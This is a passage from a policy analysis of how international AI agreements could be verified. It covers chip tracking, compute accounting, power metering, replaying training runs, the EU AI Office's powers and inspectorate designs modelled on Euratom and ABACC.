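The best arrangement probably combines reporting with on-site inspection. Just as Euratom reports nuclear stocks to the IAEA, the AI Office could send the inspectorate basic facts about each large training run, such as its date and total compute, with digests of the records behind them. Inspectors would read a random sample of those records on site, and the weights would stay with the developer or in a secure facility it accepts. This would meet the test for an independent conclusion only if the inspectorate chose the sample itself and could check the records against other evidence.

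### Fears of theft

Developers worry about giving their secrets to the AI Office, even before any global body is involved. CCIA Europe (2026), a lobby group for technology firms, objected in April to the draft rules on evaluations. It wanted the Commission to prefer API access and use deeper access only as a last resort. It also warned that one outside expert could examine several competitors' models and leak one firm's secrets to another.

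The Commission met some of these objections in the final regulation. Experts must maintain proper security measures throughout their appointment and delete data they no longer need. The Commission must consider experts' earlier evaluations when judging their independence, but it can still appoint the same person to examine competing models. Banning such appointments might leave nobody to do the work, because there are so few qualified evaluators.

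CCIA Europe's strongest objection is to the Commission's power to make a provider switch off its access logs during an evaluation. Firms use these logs to detect intruders, and the AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to keep those models secure. The final text lets the Commission have logging switched off only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. It would be safer for the Commission to keep its own log and show it to the provider afterwards, with the test questions removed.

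Governments also fear, with some basis, that inspectors will spy for their home countries. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. American officials would probably object to a Chinese inspector reading an American developer's files in Brussels, and Chinese officials would object just as strongly if the roles were reversed.

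Digests and on-site reading greatly reduce what a dishonest inspector could take. Governments could also reject individual inspectors, as they can in nuclear safeguards, but they could use that right to keep out anyone competent enough to find a problem. An AI treaty would therefore need a way to appeal against repeated refusals, like the appeal to the IAEA's Board. It would probably also need a deadline, because a developer could finish training a model while the two sides argued over who could inspect it.

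## 2025 to 2026: the checks a global AI agreement would need and which the AI Office could make

Evidence from outside a developer's own logs could include a count of the chips in the building or a record of the electricity they used. Several long studies since late 2024 discuss how inspectors could get such evidence, often under a possible agreement between the United States and China.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from a distinction the IAEA uses. A declaration can be incorrect, because it misdescribes what an operator did, or incomplete, because it leaves something out. Applied to both chips and their use, this gives an inspectorate five tasks:

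| Task | Leading method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Locate large chip clusters | Visit data centres and count chips; track new chips from the factory | Visits could start now |
| Account for the chips' use | Compare usage records with outside measurements | Billing records exist; secure meters need years of research |
| Confirm which model the chips trained or ran | Repeat random parts of the declared work | Needs a computing site that both sides trust |
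| Test the model | Run evaluations with deep access | In use, but the science is immature |
| Find hidden clusters | Combine sales records, satellite images and tips from insiders | Works fairly well for large sites only |

A cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks, so Baker and colleagues judge a verification system by its weakest task.

The studies disagree about how soon these checks could work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to very soon. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

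Much of this gap is political. Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the technical methods need years of research, but they would make up for the missing technology by giving inspectors wide physical access. Harack and colleagues assume that an agreement may have to cover secret military and intelligence work, where governments would not accept such access. An agreement limited to commercial models would avoid the hardest part of that problem, although developers also have secrets.

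### Finding the chips

Inspectors can count chips with very little technology. At a site with 10,000 declared chips, they could choose 300 serial numbers at random and look for them in the racks. If 100 of the 10,000 chips were missing, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one gone. Cameras could then watch the doors between visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also lists inspection by live video, which would save travel.

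A chip could also help prove its location by answering signals from servers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds cannot be more than 750 km away. But the chip must sign its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think this method probably needs chips that are more secure than those now in use.

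New chips are easier to track than old ones because few firms make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. An inspectorate could record each new chip at the factory and track it to a declared data centre.

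For chips already sold, Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch had identified the buildings where only 15% of the total are housed, but it was looking only for large, visible sites. Better records would probably account for many of the 4.5 million chips not traced to an owner, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million to remain unaccounted for.

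Whether a data centre can be found from above depends largely on its size. About 10,000 H100 chips, a common Nvidia AI chip, need 10 megawatts of power and large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In a test, one program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that.

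*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more optimistic about detection, but its examples are data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips, which use as much power as a small city. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that such sites are hard to hide. But they think hidden clusters are the problem most likely to defeat an agreement as better methods let developers train dangerous models on fewer chips. They say inspectors cannot completely rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner tries to conceal it.

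Scher and Thiergart would therefore focus on tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites, so ten buildings with 1,000 chips each might do the work of one large cluster, and inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites.

### What a developer would declare

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, on chips like those in the earlier example. Each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 40% of its top speed. The run then needs:

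10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours

With 10,000 chips, this takes 694 hours, or 29 days. With 1,000 chips, few enough to be hard to spot from space, it takes about nine and a half months.

The developer's declaration might look like this:

| The developer declares | An inspector could compare it with |
|---|---|
| 10,000 chips at one site, with serial numbers | A sample of the racks and the manufacturer's sales records |
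| A run from 1 to 29 March | Digests of the daily logs, sent while the run was under way |
| 6.9 million chip-hours | The cloud company's bill, if the developer rented the chips |
| 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second from each chip | A short trial of the same code on the same type of chip |
| 6.9 gigawatt-hours of electricity | The power company's meter |
| 10^25 FLOP in total | The size of the model and of its training data |

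The last comparison uses a common rule of thumb that training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights and 8.3 trillion tokens would need 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8.3 × 10^12), or about 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who has the model can count its weights but depends on the developer's records for the amount of data.

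Some of these comparisons are more independent than others. The cloud bill is useful because the cloud company and the developer keep separate records, like the fuel plant and the reactor that both report to Euratom. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates cloud billing records as usable now because companies already record chip-hours for their own purposes. But a developer that owns its data centre produces both sets of figures, and a customer can split its work among several cloud companies that do not share records with each other.

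### Why chip time is harder to balance than uranium

An inspector also has to know what the 10,000 chips did during the rest of the quarter. In 90 days they provide 21.6 million chip-hours, which the developer might divide up like this:

| Declared use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| The declared training run | 6.9 |
| Answering customers' questions | 9.0 |
| Small experiments | 1.5 |
| Idle or under repair | 4.2 |
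| Total | 21.6 |

The figures add up, but false figures could be made to add up too. If the 4.2 million hours reported as idle were used for secret training at the same speed, they would provide 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Two such quarters would be enough to train a second model above the EU threshold.

Inspectors can weigh the uranium that a fuel plant did not use, but they cannot tell by examining a chip whether it sat idle last month or trained a model. Without instruments running at the time, they have to verify enough of the declared work to show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

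A developer can also hide computing time by overstating how many chip-hours a declared run used. Suppose its chips actually achieve 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run then takes only 5.6 million chip-hours, but the developer still reports 6.9 million. That leaves almost 1.4 million chip-hours for undeclared work, enough for another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and its accounts still balance. The short trial in the earlier table could expose this, provided the developer did not slow the code down for the test.

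Some rules would make the accounts easier to check. The operator could switch off idle racks completely, since a meter and a camera can confirm that a rack has no power. For chips that answer customers' questions, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips. This would have little effect on text answers, which send very little data out of each group, but it would hinder training one large model across many groups, because the groups would have to exchange huge updates.

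Better meters inside the chips would help most, but they are furthest from use. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari warns that its counters are meant for finding faults and that software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions of such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to get into enough chips. Ansari proposes that they meet the same standard as nuclear seals, which let inspectors see tampering even if they cannot prevent it.

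### What electricity can reveal

Power meters appeal to inspectors because they can sit outside the operator's equipment. Three studies from late 2026 tested what such meters can reveal about the kind and amount of work a chip does.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to one chip's power cable. A program learned the current pattern of the chip when idle or answering questions, and raised an alarm when the pattern changed. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

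One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if that result were typical, a site with 10,000 chips would have over 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would probably have to look for alarms on many chips at once. The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute recording used to set the alarm, the program missed every part of one disguised training run and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

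A power meter for the whole building is easier to install. Training usually alternates about once a second between calculation, which needs a lot of power, and communication between chips, which needs less. Kimpson, Baker and Graham built a program to detect this pattern, described in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). It found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

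Of eight ways to hide a training run from this program, only extreme changes in the amount of work per step were effective. They hid the run in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the program still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, this method required roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model. However, all the power data was simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm could trigger a false alarm.

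Measuring the amount of computing is much harder. The energy a chip uses for each operation depends on the numbers it multiplies, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these effects on Nvidia's A100 chips. They calculated how much hidden work a power reading could fail to rule out, as a share of the most the machine could do in its declared number format.

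The worst case was 116%. It can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster. If the inspector can also repeat the declared work under the same conditions and impose other restrictions, the limit falls to 5.9%. With the 10,000 chips above running at full speed, even 5.9% would leave room for about 4.6 × 10^24 hidden operations a quarter, nearly half of the EU threshold. By comparison, the IAEA expects a standard deviation of 0.3% for the balance at a uranium fuel plant. The two figures measure error differently, but the gap is large enough to show that metering power is a much less precise way to account for computation than weighing is for uranium.

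### Which model ran, and what it can do

An inspector can check that a training run produced the declared model by repeating parts of the run. Developers save snapshots of a model's weights during training. The inspector starts from one snapshot, repeats the declared steps on the declared data and sees whether the result matches the next snapshot.

If the run above were divided by snapshots into 1,000 equal stretches, repeating 30 of them would take about 208,000 chip-hours, or about nine days on a separate cluster of 1,000 chips. A developer that had falsified 10% of the stretches would have a 96% chance of being caught, provided that repeating a falsified stretch always exposed the difference.

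Two computers can get slightly different results from the same calculation because they round numbers in a different order. Baker and colleagues think this can be fixed, and note that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on equipment that gave repeatable results. The separate cluster may be the harder problem, since both the developer and the inspectorate would have to trust it with the model and the data. Chips that keep a program secret from their owner could help, but researchers have repeatedly broken the security of similar hardware.

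Inspectors could check what a model did after training by recording what enters and leaves the data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway that makes a digest of all this traffic. The operator keeps the data, and the inspectorate later asks for some of it to be checked at a secure site. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would give a 96% chance of finding at least one. Nobody had built the gateway when they published the design, but they thought a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. The operator could still carry out a secret run behind the gateway, but would have trouble getting the results out over the wires.

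Testing the finished model is the most advanced of the five tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined in which neither the developer nor the tester had to reveal its secrets. Scher and Thiergart warn that such methods can show that inspectors tested the right model, but not that the tests measure the relevant dangers.

### The AI Office's powers, task by task

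The AI Office's legal powers suit the later tasks much better than the earlier ones:

| Task | Legal power | Staff | Physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate clusters | Can ask a provider about the chips behind its model, but the AI Act creates no chip register | No data-centre inspectorate | No right of entry |
| Account for use | Can demand records about a model from its provider, but not from a cloud company | Some specialists, with help from outside experts | Remote access to the systems that host a model |
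| Confirm the model | Can request weights, source code and training records | Some specialists, but repeat runs would need a large secure cluster | Mostly unnecessary if it gets the files |
| Test the model | Clear power to evaluate | About 40 people in the safety unit, plus outside help | Usually unnecessary |
| Find hidden clusters | No search power; can receive tips from whistleblowers | No dedicated team | No right of entry |

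The AI Office could test models for a global inspectorate, much as Euratom's inspectors weigh drums for the IAEA, but its small staff would limit it to a few thorough evaluations a year. The inspectorate could repeat some of the tests.

The Office could do some of the checks needed to confirm a model. It could compare the weights with the product on sale and examine snapshots from training, but a repeat run on the scale described above would need 1,000 chips for nine days.

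The AI Office could do little of the accounting for chips. It starts by asking about a model, whereas an inspector starts with a building and has to account for everything the chips there did. In the example above, the Office could ask about the 6.9 million chip-hours of declared training, but it would have a much weaker basis for asking about the 4.2 million idle chip-hours, since they do not belong to any model.

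The AI Office would need new legal powers as well as more staff to make these checks, but the number of staff needed is not enormous. If Europe had 100 large AI sites and two inspectors spent two days at each of them every quarter, the visits would take 1,600 inspector-days a year. Euratom's 150 inspectors spent about 4,000 days on inspections in 2010. At the same rate, the AI sites would need about 60 inspectors, which is more people than the AI Office has in its whole safety unit.

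Other public bodies hold some of the missing information. The EU's 2023 energy efficiency law requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year, unless they serve only defence or civil protection. At a kilowatt per chip, that would cover sites with as few as 500 AI chips, which are far too small for satellites to identify reliably. The reports do not show what the chips did, and a dishonest owner could fail to report. Grid companies would still see the electricity use, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that data on power use is less sensitive than most intelligence and therefore easier to share.

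### Reach through the market and reach through territory

Euratom can inspect a fuel plant because the plant stands in a member state. The AI Office can question a developer because the developer puts a model on the EU market, wherever it trained that model. The two kinds of authority cover different cases:

| Where the training takes place | Model on sale in the EU | Model never offered in the EU |
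|---|---|---|
| In the EU | The AI Office can question the provider | The AI Office probably has no power over the run |
| Outside the EU | The AI Office can question the provider, but the site is abroad | The AI Office has no power over the run |

An inspectorate with Euratom's kind of authority would cover the whole top row and none of the bottom one.

The EU's authority over companies that sell in its market is very valuable because most AI computing takes place elsewhere. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a paper from a Brussels think tank, puts Europe's share of global AI compute at 5%. If the 20.2 million chips that Epoch counted were distributed the same way, about a million would be in Europe. Inspectors who could work only in Europe would miss most large training runs, including those of the American developers that the AI Office already questions.

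The threat of losing European customers also gives the Office influence that Euratom never had over foreign plants. If an American developer refuses to explain a training run in Texas, the Commission can fine it or restrict its model in Europe. But the Commission cannot send anyone to count the chips there, and the developer could avoid future duties by withdrawing from the European market, which is easier than moving a uranium plant out of Spain.

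The top right of the table shows a more awkward gap for a global agreement. A foreign company could rent 10,000 chips in Spain, train a model there and use it only outside Europe. Other countries would expect Europe to know about a training run on its territory, but the AI Act was not designed to find it. Baker and colleagues think it reasonable to expect host governments to notice violations on their territory sooner than an international inspectorate would. The EU could give the AI Office or another body that job for commercial sites, but only with a new law that covered data-centre owners and included a right of entry.

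The territorial part of the job will grow. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans to support up to five AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. At the speed in the example, one gigafactory could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in less than three days. Five would have about half a million chips, or about half of Europe's estimated stock above.

These sites would also be a good place to test verification. Because public money will help pay for them, the EU could make meters and access for inspectors a condition of its support. Installing the equipment during construction would be easier than adding it later, just as the IAEA and ABACC find it easier to check Brazil's prototype reactor while it is still being built.

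### The open letter and the claims already on file

In November 2026, an open letter asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute use and evaluation results. According to Uuk's newsletter, two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined the three organisations behind the letter, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

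The AI Office is already entitled to developers' compute claims. The AI Act requires developers to document the compute used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines let a developer calculate its training compute either from its chips and their running time or from the size of the model and its data, and the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. For a 10^25 FLOP run, that margin is about 2 million chip-hours.

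Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, and that none had an independent technical way to verify them. Commission officials have since publicly described questions to developers, none of which concerns total training compute. The Office could, however, consult the experts in measuring compute on the Scientific Panel.

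The AI Office could start checking developers' compute reports without new powers. If a developer reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, the Office could request the cloud bills and training data records, then count the model's weights itself. If the bills showed 6.9 million chip-hours and the model and its data implied 10^25 FLOP, the developer would have to explain the difference. This would catch a careless or clumsy understatement, but not a developer that owned its chips and falsified all its records consistently, because the Office would have no meter readings or other company's books to compare them with.

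Evaluation results are easier to check because the Office can repeat the test. Suppose a developer reports that its model completed 12% of a set of dangerous hacking tasks. The Office could run 50 of them, chosen at random, and would expect about six successes. Twenty would be far too many to explain by chance. The developer might have reported falsely, or the Office's testers might have given the model better tools and more attempts. To tell which, the Office would also need the developer's exact test conditions. ENISA's work on Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models suggests that the EU has begun to build this capacity, at least for hacking.

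## 2026: proposals for a global AI body and the place of a regional layer

The AI Office can work for a global inspectorate only if governments create one. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, AI came up in 128 of 194 statements, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it. The main proposals from that autumn deal with standards, testing and incident reports, and none explicitly provides for inspectors in data centres.

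### What the proposals contain

Finland and Norway published the broadest proposal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. The leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed it, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification" and convene governments when models cross certain capability thresholds.

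"Enable verification" could mean that an institution publishes test methods for others to use, approves laboratories, or sends its own inspectors. The signatories do not say which they prefer, and they ask governments only to explore the idea.

The signatories also call on regional organisations to work with governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region get access to expertise and trusted evaluation. But they ask only UN member states to explore a new institution, and the EU is not a member state. Von der Leyen's signature suggests that the Commission wants to be involved, though it gives the Commission no role in verification.

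Canada has proposed a "technology stability board". Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with other G7 countries and said the board would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators but cannot bind them or inspect banks. The European Commission and the European Central Bank are both members, so a similar AI body could easily give the Commission a seat.

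Uuk reports that the organisations behind November's open letter to EU leaders want the EU to back Canada's board. On 3 December, Solomon was still saying that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

France instead brought governments and companies together in Paris on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models, and the developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training. CeSIA, the French safety group that signed the open letter, said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

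The Dutch government's copy of the declaration lists verification among the areas that urgently need results. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published a day earlier, does not include the word in the same passage. The difference matters little in practice, because none of the three commitments that follow provides for inspectors. The signatories promise to explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports would help, but not to create one.

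The declaration also fits the EU poorly. Developers are to meet safety standards under the oversight of "competent national authorities", but the AI Office supervises general-purpose models in the EU. Finland, France and the Netherlands signed the declaration, but the Commission is not listed as a signatory.

| Proposal | Verification | Role for regional bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Finland and Norway's call | An institution able to "enable verification", with no inspection right | Standards, incident reports and access to expertise |
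| Canada's board | Tests before release, as Solomon describes it | None announced |
| Paris Declaration | Independent evaluation under national oversight | None |

At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further than these texts on one point by proposing systems that would let states assess advanced models and verify one another's commitments (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards and fast incident reporting. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had suffered the July break-in, suggested making developers share the full record of what an AI agent did. Such records could help a global body investigate an incident, but they would not help it find an undeclared training run.

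### Washington, Beijing and Brussels

The United States has opposed a global body all year. In February, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the country "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). In September, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology (The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026)). The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

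China is more open to the idea, at least in public. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* notes that China is also building up its own proposed World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. But neither China nor the United States joined the Finnish and Norwegian call (The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026)).

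The United States and China have been willing to deal with each other directly. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between them on AI incidents. Axios reported in September 2026 that the deal included regular talks and a channel for incidents (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). After the two presidents met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

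An AI agreement between two governments is consistent with Trump's rejection of a global body and may be the only kind he would sign, but it would leave Europe out.

The EU is trying again to change Trump's mind. In her annual speech in September, von der Leyen called for pacing the development of the most advanced models and promised closer cooperation with Canada, Britain and others (Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026)). In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. Uuk, summarising the Financial Times, reports that Brussels hopes a weakened Trump will make a global pact more likely. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

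The US congressional election will probably help less than EU officials hope. Congress can pass laws on AI testing, hold hearings and withhold funding, but the president negotiates treaties, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. A more realistic aim for the next two years is an arrangement among willing countries that the United States could join later. It could still cover American developers' models sold in those countries.

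### Three designs and one training run

Published work already compares AI verification with nuclear verification. Baker and colleagues borrow the IAEA's distinction between incorrect and incomplete declarations, and Ansari uses nuclear seals as a standard for chip meters. Neither the Finnish and Norwegian call nor the Paris Declaration mentions Euratom or ABACC. The three designs below and the arguments about them are inferences from the history of those two bodies.

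Suppose a treaty requires developers to declare the size of every training run above 10^25 FLOP. An American developer rents 100,000 chips in a Spanish data centre and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which takes 58 days at the speed in the earlier examples. The developer declares only half of this compute and records the other 29 days as time the chips spent answering customers' questions.

In a Euratom-type arrangement, the developer and the owner of the data centre both report to an EU inspectorate, which could be part of the AI Office. Its inspectors count the chips, install meters and collect daily logs. The global inspectorate receives the same meter readings and picks five of the 58 days to check for itself. If it chooses at random after the developer has handed over its records, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five days has a false entry. The meters would then need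 to show that the chips were training a model that day, which current methods can do fairly well but not perfectly.

If the developer is caught, the Commission can fine it or restrict its model in Europe. The US government might well call the finding political, since Trump has already accused the EU of robbing American companies. The global inspectorate's own evidence would therefore protect the Commission against that charge, as well as providing a check on the Commission's work.

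Under an arrangement modelled on ABACC, two rivals, the United States and China, would inspect each other's sites alongside a global body. Like ABACC, their agency would cover only its two members' territory, so it would have no right to enter a data centre in Spain. An American developer could therefore avoid Chinese inspectors by renting chips in Europe.

The two governments could extend the agreement to their companies' work abroad, but Spain and the EU would have to let the inspectors in. Chinese and global inspectors would then examine the same logs at the same time, and the Chinese inspectors would have a strong reason to check the 29 days closely. If they found the false entries, the agency would inform the US government, which would have to act against the developer under American law. It might delay if it wanted the developer to stay ahead.

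As a relay, the AI Office collects the developer's declaration and passes it on without inspecting anything, much as Euratom does with some of the information under the Additional Protocol. The global body receives a figure of 10^26 FLOP. It might also ask for the data centre's bill, but the bill would be consistent with the developer's account, because the developer did rent all the chips for all 58 days and the bill does not show what they were doing.

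| | Euratom type | ABACC type | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects the Spanish site | EU inspectors, with global inspectors checking a sample | Chinese and global inspectors | Nobody, unless the global body sends its own inspectors |
| Who could find the false 29 days | Either inspectorate | Either inspectorate | The global body's inspectors, or a whistleblower |
| Who acts against the developer | The Commission | The US government | The Commission, once somebody finds the breach |
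| What it needs besides a global treaty | An EU law on data-centre reports and entry | A US–China accord, and consent from Spain and the EU | Little, if the model is on sale in the EU |

The Euratom type handles this case best, but it needs the most new European law. A relay could start soonest. But if the developer never offered the model in Europe, even the relay would need a new law, because the AI Office probably could not demand the declaration.

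A regional body that only relays developers' reports can still be useful if the global body checks them. In most of the world, national authorities do roughly this job for the IAEA, and it works because the IAEA then sends its own inspectors. A global AI body without inspectors would get only developers' unverified claims from a relay.

### What a regional layer would add

The simplest argument for a regional layer is that it reduces the number of counterparts a global body would have. The UN has 193 member states. With the EU acting for its 27 members, the body would have 167 counterparts for commercial models. This is a modest gain, especially as most of those countries have no large AI data centres. The benefit would be greater inside Europe, where a developer would deal with one set of forms and one group of inspectors.

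The Commission's existing legal powers are a better reason for a regional layer. A new global body would have no authority to fine a company or take its model off the market, and governments would be slow to grant it. The Commission can already do both, and it can also demand a model's weights. A global body could find breaches and leave the Commission to punish them, as the IAEA did in the Portuguese case.

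Local trust is harder to judge. No EU government seems to fear its neighbours' AI models as West Germany's neighbours once feared a German bomb, so a European AI inspectorate would not calm a rivalry. It would still be useful, because Spain, for example, would probably accept visits from Commission officials more readily than from Chinese or American ones, and the officials would be subject to European courts if they leaked a secret.

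The old complaint about self-inspection is stronger for some sites than for others. In the Spanish case, European officials would be inspecting an American company and would have no obvious reason to hide what it did. Other countries would have more reason to worry if the developer were Mistral, the French company that European politicians hope will compete with the Americans, and most reason to worry at the planned gigafactories, which the EU is helping to pay for. A global inspectorate could respond by checking one day in ten at sites that foreign companies use and one in three at sites with public European money. That would be awkward for the EU, whose officials disliked it when the IAEA began treating similar plants unequally.

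Delay is a more serious objection for AI than for uranium. Monthly reports are frequent enough for low-enriched uranium, which takes months to turn into weapon components. If the Spanish run began on 1 March, it would end on 27 April, and the April report would arrive after the model was finished. A regional body that received the data first and forwarded it later would make it impossible to stop a dangerous run in time. The meters should therefore send readings to both inspectorates at the same time, as some equipment in European nuclear plants already does.

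The two inspectorates could also duplicate each other's work, but an AI treaty could limit this by including the "one job, one person" rule from the start. Even so, a European layer would save the global body little work. An earlier example assumed that visiting 100 large AI sites in Europe would take 1,600 inspector-days a year. If EU inspectors made these visits and the global body rechecked a tenth of their work, the global body would save 1,440 days. But Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI compute. If it also had 5% of the large sites, visiting every large site worldwide would take 32,000 inspector-days a year, so the saving would be 4.5%. The share could be higher, because sites elsewhere may be larger and therefore fewer.

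Other regions could not easily add to that saving. Of the 20 countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian call, eight are in the EU. Others, such as Kenya, Singapore and Kazakhstan, belong to regional organisations, but none of these organisations appears to have an office with legal powers over AI models. The United States and China, where most of the chips are, would each deal with the global body through a national authority. Other countries would not accept either authority's findings without checking them, so the global body would still need a large inspectorate of its own.

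A regional layer therefore makes sense in Europe mainly because the Commission has power over companies. It is much less useful for reducing the number of inspectors needed, and delaying a global agreement until every region had built such a layer would be a mistake.

Starting in Europe also has a political risk. If the EU's inspectors were the only ones working for several years, American developers would face checks in Spain that they did not face in Texas, and some would move their training runs home. The EU could limit this by asking developers for the same records on any model for the European market, wherever they trained it, although it could not inspect sites abroad.

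### Could the United States and China copy ABACC?

Mutual inspection can be slow to set up, even though it needs only two governments to agree and so appeals to people who think a global body is out of reach. Argentina and Brazil signed their cooperation agreement in 1980, and ABACC's first inspections came 12 years later. If the incident channel of September 2026 were the equivalent of the 1980 agreement, the first American and Chinese inspections would take place in 2038 at the same pace.

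Two countries in a hurry could move faster than that, but they would have several gaps to fill. Argentina and Brazil had both promised not to make nuclear weapons, so ABACC's inspectors knew what would count as a breach. The United States and China have not publicly ruled out building any kind of AI model. Until they do, an inspector could report how large a training run was but not whether it broke a rule.

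The ABACC model also depends on inspectors borrowed from each country's industry. In AI, that would mean an engineer from a Chinese developer reading OpenAI's training logs and then returning to their job at a competitor. To avoid this, the agency would have to hire full-time inspectors and restrict where they could work afterwards. It would also have to recruit them from a field where companies pay very well.

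ABACC also worked alongside the IAEA almost from the beginning. Without a global AI body, other countries would have to rely on the findings of a joint American and Chinese agency, and they might suspect the two leading powers of using the agency to keep them behind.

The United States and China also lack a shared grievance like the one that drew Argentina and Brazil together. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) lists the growing competition between American and Chinese companies among the obstacles to cooperation, along with disagreement over the role of the UN.

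GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* finds that American and Chinese rules cover similar severe dangers and require developers to report serious incidents. But its American examples are state laws in California and New York, and the federal government would have to sign any accord.

The best argument against this pessimism comes from the Cold War. From 1988 American and Soviet inspectors checked each other's missile bases under a treaty that banned a class of missiles, although the two countries trusted each other much less than Argentina and Brazil did. But they had already been negotiating over nuclear arms for almost two decades, and their task was easier because an inspector can count missiles and watch workers destroy them without learning how to build one.

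In this respect, chips are more like missiles than training logs are. The United States and China could begin by counting chips at a few declared sites and agreeing on what each must report as an incident. Neither step would require engineers from one country to read code from the other's companies. Both would give officials some of the practical contact that Argentine and Brazilian engineers had before anyone asked them to inspect each other.
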